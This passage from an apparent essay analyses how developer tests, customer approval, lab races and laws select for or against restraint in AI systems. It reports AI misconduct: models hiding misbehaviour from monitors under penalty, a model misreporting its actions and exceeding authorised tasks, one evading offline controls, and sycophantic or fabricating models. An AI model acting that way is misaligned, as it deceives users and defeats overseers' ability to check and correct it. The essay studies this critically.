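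A second limit applies to any selection criterion. Under Harris's assumptions, the value of the whole population to people converges to the average value of the programs with the highest fitness, provided that this average is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness. A benchmark that tracks usefulness well among ordinary systems may track it poorly among the highest scorers, which are the systems that come to dominate the population. If a single bad system could do unlimited harm, a good average among the fittest programs does not ensure a good outcome, because a very small remaining share of bad systems could do more harm than the others do good.

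Objective criteria also work better for some kinds of restraint than for others. A program can check whether an agent's report matches a log of its actions and whether the agent stayed within its permissions. But a person or another model usually has to judge whether an answer gave the user a misleading impression.

### How severe a penalty should be

A developer that catches misconduct has to decide how much to penalise it, and a heavier penalty is not always better. Baker and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Lo and Zhao cite, penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and kept doing it.

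Lo and Zhao have a small mathematical model of this problem. People judge each AI system, and a system they classify as self-directed loses a share $\pi$ of its growth, the penalty. They make a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The model has four types, which pass on their behaviour unchanged. The self-directed type uses everything for its own growth. The compliant type does what people want, at a cost of restraint $c$. The display type is self-directed but pays a cost $c_D$ to look compliant, and the escape type pays $c_E$ to grow through channels that people don't control. If $m$ is the growth factor without costs or penalties, the four growth factors are

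$$g_S = m\,[1-(1-\varepsilon)\pi], \quad g_C = m(1-c)(1-\varepsilon\pi), \quad g_D = m(1-c_D), \quad g_E = m(1-c_E)$$

Comparing $g_C$ with the other three gives the range of penalties for which compliance grows fastest:

$$\frac{c}{1-2\varepsilon+c\varepsilon} \;<\; \pi \;<\; \frac{\min(c_D, c_E)-c}{\varepsilon(1-c)}$$

In Lo and Zhao's example restraint costs 10%, evaluators err 10% of the time, display costs 15% and escape costs 20%. The lower limit is 0.10/0.81, or about 0.12, and the upper limit is 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56. Their table of growth factors, as shares of $m$, has one penalty below this range, one inside it and one above:

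| Type | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Fastest type | Self-directed | Compliant | Display |

A weak penalty doesn't offset the disadvantage of restraint. A severe one harms compliant systems that evaluators have misjudged but doesn't affect systems that only look compliant. Even between these extremes, the advantage of compliant systems can be small. At a penalty of 0.3, they grow 2.7% faster than systems that only look compliant, so they need about 26 cycles to double their lead.

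The limits are very sensitive to the error rate. With the other figures unchanged, an error rate of 5% removes the upper limit, so any penalty above 0.11 works. At 20% the range shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.28, and above about 27% no penalty favours compliance. Making display harder also helps. Raising its cost from 15% to 20% would remove the upper limit too, but if display cost no more than honest compliance, no penalty could work. In this model a developer gains more from better tests than from harsher consequences.

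The figures rest on strong assumptions. The four types are fixed, no shocks hit them and nobody rewards good conduct. Display and escape always succeed, and the burden they place on a model doesn't rise with the penalty. Lo and Zhao describe such thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody has measured how much of a burden display places on a real model.

### The models that OpenAI held back

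OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are the clearest public examples of developer selection on safety grounds. In August the company slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, telling Axios that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model. The release began in stages on 3 September, with the strongest cyber abilities reserved for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI was concerned about how people could misuse the model, which is a separate question from whether the model kept to its limits.

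On 28 September, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* recounts that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal's report did not identify the evaluations.

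GPT-6.1 was also less prone than earlier versions to slacken when a task became difficult, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. Jain said such a trade-off arises in anything to do with safety and alignment. This is a real example of the negative correlation in the case of the ten candidates. Training the model to finish tasks, which customers want, apparently also made it more willing to continue without asking. The evidence covers only one model and comes from a company's account of its own tests, but it supports the premise that some restraint reduces performance.

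The episode also supports Boudry and Friederich. OpenAI noticed the model's fault and kept it off the market at a commercial cost, as a breeder might withhold an animal that bites. But the episode doesn't show how often models with similar faults pass, because a developer shelves only the models whose faults its tests detect. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the version it did release, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet according to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) without authority. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests, and a developer that relied on only one test would rank the models according to which one it chose.

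OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. It had paused that training because, in a separate incident, a different model got around the controls meant to keep it offline.

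The delay probably set OpenAI back only a little. If its compute would otherwise have doubled in a year, two months without growth would have left that compute about 11% smaller. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale throughout, so the real loss was presumably much less. A loss of that size matters for selection only if it recurs, which would happen if models that a laxer rival would have released kept failing a strict developer's tests.

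Shelving a release doesn't necessarily remove a model from its lineage, since OpenAI may have gone on training the same base model. If it did, whether the fault would return depends on where it came from. A fault from the last stage of training would disappear when OpenAI redid that stage, while one in the base weights could persist. Bloomberg did not report whether GPT-6.2 shares a base model with GPT-6.1, or how GPT-6.2 did on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 had failed. The OpenAI claims that Bloomberg reported concern the new model's slides, documents and spreadsheets, its efficiency on difficult tasks, and its lead over Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a benchmark of professional work.

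## What customers and audiences reward

Once a developer releases a model, customers strongly influence how fast its lineage grows, because their payments buy compute for the next cycle. If customers prefer restrained models, competition favours Alder over Cedar.

### The optimistic case

In a 2023 response to Hendrycks, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that AIs will evolve to please us for a while, because people reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, just as they were then choosing GPT-4 over GPT-3.5. Few people look for ruthlessness when they hire an employee or a research assistant, though some buyers may want a ruthless agent. Economists have also worked out how to write contracts under which both the person paying and the person working gain when the job is done well. Cowen thought such contracts might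 work on AIs too, and that people would stop investing in an AI that shirked altogether. He couldn't understand how Hendrycks had reached a probability of doom above 80% without a formal model that included these points.

In Lo and Zhao's model, which includes human choices, helping people benefits a lineage only if they support the lineages that helped them. Cowen's hope therefore depends on whether people can tell which lineages those are.

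Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar conclusion from biology. An organism must find food and repair itself to survive, and natural selection has given it drives that help it do so, including a drive to dominate rivals. An AI system produces answers for other people and does nothing to maintain its own electricity supply. He argues that people select technologies for usefulness, and that machine learning speeds this up because training strengthens the responses people like without waiting for the market to eliminate bad products. He therefore expects AI systems to become submissive or sycophantic, flattering their users and agreeing with them too readily. He worries that chatbots will reinforce people's delusions or despair.

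Heylighen is probably right that selection by customers doesn't produce a lust for power, but the evolutionary argument doesn't depend on one. He also treats usefulness and the satisfaction of users' preferences as much the same thing, but they differ whenever the useful answer is unwelcome, and users then favour the model that gives the welcome one.

### Approval and accuracy

People tend to approve of chatbots that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than other answers and placed more trust in the competence and integrity of the model that gave them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most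 like to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

More flattery doesn't always win more approval, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while a fourth had no special instructions. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

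Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and another 198 each got feedback from one version on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary model. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

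This looks like the version of the drift model in which growth peaks at an optimum. The ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, may be close to that peak, so a developer would lose approval by making it more accurate and gain none by making it more flattering. The result is limited because policy questions have no agreed answers and the accurate version didn't lead to better emails. Participants therefore had little reason to value its accuracy, whereas someone preparing a tax return might. The accurate version may also have had a cooler manner, despite instructions to be respectful, and ratings don't necessarily predict purchases.

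Some users notice flattery and turn against it. In about 1.3% of the discussions examined in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users said that sycophancy had damaged their trust, because praise given to everything is worthless as a judgement. Others welcomed the validation and credited it with improving their mental health.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

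Customers' approval changed a model on a very large scale at OpenAI. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers by combining signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

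OpenAI's update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It launched the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, and that the one it released stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. A lineage grows when its users return, so OpenAI was selecting almost directly for fitness.

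OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained at once. When one of them mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the model replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user feedback is good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

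Cowen could claim the episode as partial support, since customers saw the fault and got rid of the most conspicuous part of it within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI went back no further because the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a harmful trait spreads because it is attached to a useful one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died.

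In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Some users felt they had lost a friend, and after they protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far. He told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an attached memo set a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

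OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users, or about 100,000 people (Fortune, 2026), still chose it each day. That percentage understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. Its traits also carried over to later models. OpenAI (2026) writes that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm the model is. A warm model is not necessarily sycophantic, since it can still tell people they are wrong. But OpenAI also promised to address unnecessary refusals and "preachy" responses, so customers were pushing to change what the model would refuse as well as its manner.

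### Moloch's Bargain

ChatGPT's users were at least judging a service meant for them. When a company uses a model to write advertisements, the company is the customer, but the model is trying to persuade other people.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over audiences of this kind. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions asked for persuasive messages that stayed faithful to the source.

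For each item the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with short biographies, one of them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who each commented on both messages and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model on the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the other. In a second method, text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, so it could learn which parts of a message worked. Trained and untrained versions then competed on the test items, and GPT-4o checked their messages for bad behaviour.

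The table gives the results for text feedback. A trained model as persuasive as the untrained one would win 50% of comparisons.

| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Comparisons won | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Comparisons won | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections | Figures not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
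| Social media | Comparisons won | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media | Figures not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Bad behaviour increased in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was the figures in Llama's social media posts. One trained model claimed a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. El and Zou count any figure missing from the source as disinformation, so their measure includes some trivial errors as well as serious ones.

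The paper's headline figures are easy to misread because most of them pair results from different models or training methods. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama after text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, which is less than the variation between repeated runs of the check. The election figures pair Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from one model and one training method.

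El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama. The trained version won 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its score with the simulated audience. The statistical test treated every choice as independent, although 38 people made all of them, so the result is less certain than it appears. The participants never received a product, so they could not discover false claims and hold them against the seller.

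The team then repeated the experiment with simulated audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Persuasiveness rose at least as much as before. Misrepresentation still rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%, but electoral disinformation didn't change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. The effect of competition for approval on honesty therefore depended on who was judging.

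The experiment doesn't show that dishonesty caused the extra sales. Training Llama with text feedback added 0.32 misleading pitches per hundred. Even if each of them had turned a certain loss into a win, they would account for only 0.32 points of its 5.9-point gain, and without them it would have lost at most 0.6% of its sales. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. On social media, Qwen's extra invented figures could account for up to 3.1 points of its 7.5-point gain, so avoiding them would have lost it at most 5.4% of its wins. Llama's posts gained engagement while their invented figures became rarer.

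El and Zou's models were small, and both the audience and the judge came from the GPT-4o family. El and Zou accept that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might reduce the effect. Other work on competing agents suggests that the most deceptive agent doesn't always win. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding against each other deceived by default, but explicit permission to deceive made them lie more without helping them win. One group of strong models won 80% of contests without that permission and 66% with it.

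### What firms ask of their agents

Businesses that use AI agents can watch them work, so their choices are some of the best evidence about what paying customers want. The clearest figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask its user before taking many kinds of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users turned down only 3% of these requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

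A user who rejects 3% of permission requests approves about 32 for every one they reject. Cedar's model doesn't ask when the answer would probably be yes, which is the behavior these users were paying for. But an agent that acts without asking because its owner turned off the requests is still obeying its permissions. These customers are widening the agent's limits, not rewarding a model for ignoring them. The risk is that people check less of what agents do, which makes real breaches harder to notice.

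In August 2026 Anthropic made a compromise the default on its individual and team plans. A classifier (a separate model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) now examines each action and blocks those that look harmful. This is stricter for users who had switched everything off. By Anthropic's own figures, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. The comparison is rough because people may use the two modes for different work. But it suggests that engineers can make a limit less burdensome without removing it, which would weaken the selection pressure against limits.

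Most accounts of what business buyers say about this trade-off come from sellers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents three of Anthropic's customers, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health, as balancing speed against safety, and describes human review as a bottleneck once agents run for hours or in parallel. Vendors choose which customers to feature, so this is better evidence of how Anthropic thinks safety sells than of how many firms would pay for it.

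Revenue is also weak evidence that customers reward restraint. Anthropic advertises its concern for safety, but if it grows quickly, buyers may be paying for better code. A restrained developer with a strong model can make the covariance between growth and restraint positive even if restraint itself loses sales. Separating the effect of restraint from that of skill would require comparing equally skilled models that differ only in restraint, and such pairs are rare.

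There is also little evidence that customers leave a developer after an incident. Companies announce revenue and user numbers but rarely cancellations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, after the crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, but some users might have left without anyone outside OpenAI knowing why. The pressure that Turley reported to his staff came from users' lack of enthusiasm for the safer model.

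### The size and sign of the cost

Whether restraint pays depends largely on whether buyers can see a breach. Suppose that breaking some limit adds a share $g$ to a lineage's growth in a cycle, that buyers discover the breach with probability $d$, and that they then withdraw business worth a share $L$ of its growth. Restraint grows faster when

$$dL > g$$

If a breach gains a seller 0.5% and discovery costs 20%, restraint is more profitable once buyers discover more than one breach in 40. If they discover only one in a thousand, the seller keeps almost all of the gain on average.

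Some breaches are obvious, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or a chatbot calling every idea brilliant. For these, $d$ is close to 1 and restraint helps the lineage grow. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April update after three days fits this, although it came before anyone could measure lost business. Visibility doesn't help restraint when buyers dislike the restraint. Users see every refusal and every request for permission, and many would prefer fewer.

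Other breaches stay hidden. A user who feels understood can't easily learn that the model would have agreed with the opposite opinion. The experiments on approval suggest that models are at a disadvantage if they don't flatter users this way, but they measured ratings and choices, which nobody has yet converted into growth factors. The most concrete numbers are the upper limits from El and Zou's results. If refusing to mislead customers reduces growth by 0.6% per unit of restraint, selection lowers average restraint by about 1.2 units in the twenty-cycle model, too little to distinguish from random drift. At 5.4%, the upper limit for one of the two AI models on social media, the fall would be about 11 units. So the same kind of dishonesty could be commercially negligible or as rewarding as the worked examples assumed, depending on the market and the model.

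When a breach harms someone other than the buyer, the seller may lose nothing when the breach is discovered. A campaign that hires a model to write posts may know that the figures are invented and still renew the contract because the posts work. In such cases $L$ has to come from outside the transaction, through fines and liability or through the platforms where agents do business. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) surveys earlier work and finds that agents repeatedly deceive, flatter or collude when honesty doesn't earn the highest payoff. It proposes that platforms penalize an agent's reputation, because a marketplace operator controls the incentives on its platform even when it can't change the models that trade there.

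## Races between laboratories and states, and agreements to limit them

Fines and liability can make dishonesty expensive when customers don't mind it. But the governments that would impose these penalties and the developers that would have to accept them are each competing with rivals over AI. A developer that slows down to make a model safer may lose its position to a rival, and a government that slows its own developers may lose its lead to another country. This rivalry discourages restraint, and can do so even when every competitor would prefer a slower race.

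### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which $n$ teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

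A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival's AI works, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

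$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu/(en)$ is more than 1, where $n$ is the number of teams, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$. With $\mu$ and $e$ both equal to 1, each of two teams chooses a safety level of 0.5, and each of five chooses 0.2, so adding three teams raises the risk from 50% to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. These are the chances of disaster when $\mu$ is 1:

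| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and here so does having fewer teams. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when every team knows all the capabilities, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. If it is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$, it chooses a safety level of $\Delta/e$, where $e$ is the enmity, or 1 if that is smaller. Public benchmarks probably put today's developers close to this case. The harmful knowledge is about who is ahead, so safety inspections could still help. Inspectors who confirm that every team is taking precautions would make it easier for the teams to agree on taking more.

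In the model, a team that is 0.1 safer than all its rivals wins with probability $(1-0.1/\mu)^n/n$. When $\mu$ is 1, it loses 19% of its chance of winning against one rival and 41% against four. When $\mu$ is 10, skill matters far more than cutting corners, and a team with four rivals loses only about 5%, the figure used in the earlier worked examples. The teams in the model then all choose full safety, because a slightly better chance of winning isn't worth the added risk of disaster. But selection depends only on growth, so a 5% disadvantage still shifts the population even when no sensible developer would cut safety to avoid it.

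The biggest simplification is that teams get nothing until somebody wins. Real AI developers sell products all the way through.

### When safety rules help and when they hurt

Han, Pereira and colleagues added those sales in *To regulate or not* (2019). Their race lasts $W$ rounds. In each round the teams share earnings of 4, and whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000. Safe teams pay 1 per round for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams pay nothing and move at a higher speed $v$, but with probability $p$ a setback wipes out their gains. They also lose a round's earnings if inspectors catch them in that round.

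Each team in the model always acts safely, never acts safely, or starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move. The population has 100 teams, which tend to imitate those doing better, so successful strategies spread much as fit lineages do.

If the race is short, the prize decides everything. Over 100 rounds it is worth 100 per round, against earnings of 4. Count half the prize per round as one unit. Two safe teams get 1 each, and two unsafe teams get $(1-p)v$ each, so everyone does better being safe when

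$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{v}$$

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth $2(1-p)v$, and the safe team gets nothing. To see which strategy spreads more easily, add up what each one earns against both kinds of opponent. Safety earns $1 + 0$ and unsafety earns $3(1-p)v$, so safety spreads only when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3v}$$

If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams choose safety without being told to. Below 0.33, they choose speed and are better off on average, so a safety rule would leave them worse off. Between the limits, they choose speed although all of them would gain if everyone were safe, so a safety rule helps only in this range. The range widens with more competitors, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize. For five teams, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.94.

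In a longer race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so teams depend mostly on what they earn during the race, and safe strategies spread unless both the risk and the chance of detection are low. Han and colleagues find that in some cases where both are low, the population would benefit if unsafe teams moved faster, so rules that discourage them do harm. A follow-up, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), similarly finds that sanctions that slow down unsafe developers usually improve safety, but very effective ones can suppress innovation that was worth its risk.

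I would be wrong to read "benefit" here as benefit to the public.

 

The model averages the payoffs of the racing teams and counts nobody else. If bystanders would bear part of a disaster, safety becomes the better choice for society at a lower risk than 0.33, and the range in which rules help is wider than the formula implies.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, was binding regardless of what its rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

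Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues, in line with race models, that the overall risk depends on all developers, so if one paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their influence. Anthropic added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

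A hypothetical example shows when Anthropic's argument holds. Four developers have 100 units of compute each. One has a restraint score of 1 and the others 0, so the average weighted by compute is 0.25. Over the next year, the other three double their compute. If the strict developer pauses and stays at 100 units, the average falls to 0.14. If it continues and ends the year with 5% less compute than each rival, the average is 0.24, which supports Anthropic's argument. But the pledge applied when the developer couldn't make its next model safe enough. If continuing produced a model with a score of 0.5, the average would be 0.12, lower than with the pause. In this example, pausing gives the higher average whenever the next model would keep less than about 59% of the old one's restraint.

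The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires a public report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations more closely when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

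This resembles the strategy in Han and colleagues' model that copies its opponent, except that their conditional teams start safe. If every developer instead waits for evidence that the others have started, none of them will start. Copying also doesn't help much in a short race, since the unsafe team may win before anyone can respond.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Three days after Anthropic changed its policy, the US government punished it for keeping a limit on the use of Claude. In July 2025 the Defense Department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. In later negotiations the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

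On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that governments had historically reserved the label for foreign adversaries.

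Laurie Harris and Clare Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe how the market responded. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and some users uninstalled ChatGPT in protest. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after the announcement. By May, xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not Anthropic, had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. Some defence contractors dropped Claude while others waited.

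The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the rate it reported that February, and by May that rate had more than tripled. Hegseth's order to contractors could have cost Anthropic far more, because it applied to companies whose work with Anthropic had nothing to do with the military.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government wanted to make an example of a critic, although it was free to choose another supplier. In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That statute defines risk more broadly and doesn't require hostile intent. According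 to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic has challenged the ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that the company was "definitely" still a risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

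The case is evidence that a state in a military race can penalise restraint directly and by more than a lost sale, but also that the penalty may not decide which developers grow. Anthropic's revenue rose steeply in the same months, though probably more because of its skill at programming than its principles. The two sides were also partly arguing about whose limits count. Michael complained that a supplier shouldn't be able to rule out weapons work for its customer. A model that always obeyed the Pentagon would meet the Pentagon's standard of restraint but not Anthropic's.

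Developers have sometimes paused despite rivalry, as OpenAI did when it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions fit the race models, because in Han and colleagues' basic model the unsafe team itself suffers the setback. A developer whose agents escape their controls faces lawsuits and angry regulators, so it has reason to stop. It can also expect to restart once it has fixed the fault. Anthropic's old pledge, by contrast, could have kept the company waiting for safeguards that nobody knew how to build while its rivals moved on.

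### What laws and governments require

An agreement can weaken selection against restraint by placing the same burden on every lineage, so that less restrained lineages no longer grow faster. It can also penalise lax lineages enough to make restraint an advantage. How far existing rules do either depends on what they require and whom they cover.

GovAI describes company policies like Anthropic's as a foundation for three laws: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The EU law allows regulators to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a breach adds 1% to a developer's revenue and the fine is the full 3%, complying is more profitable once regulators catch more than one breach in three. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million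 per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $47 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.002% of revenue, so any real deterrent has to come from publicity.

Both laws have gaps. The EU's doesn't apply to AI used only for military or national security purposes, which is where the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic. California's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small lineage can grow quickly before it has to comply. Exempting small firms is reasonable and does little damage if the duties take effect as soon as a firm grows large, but by then a habit of cutting corners may be hard to remove.

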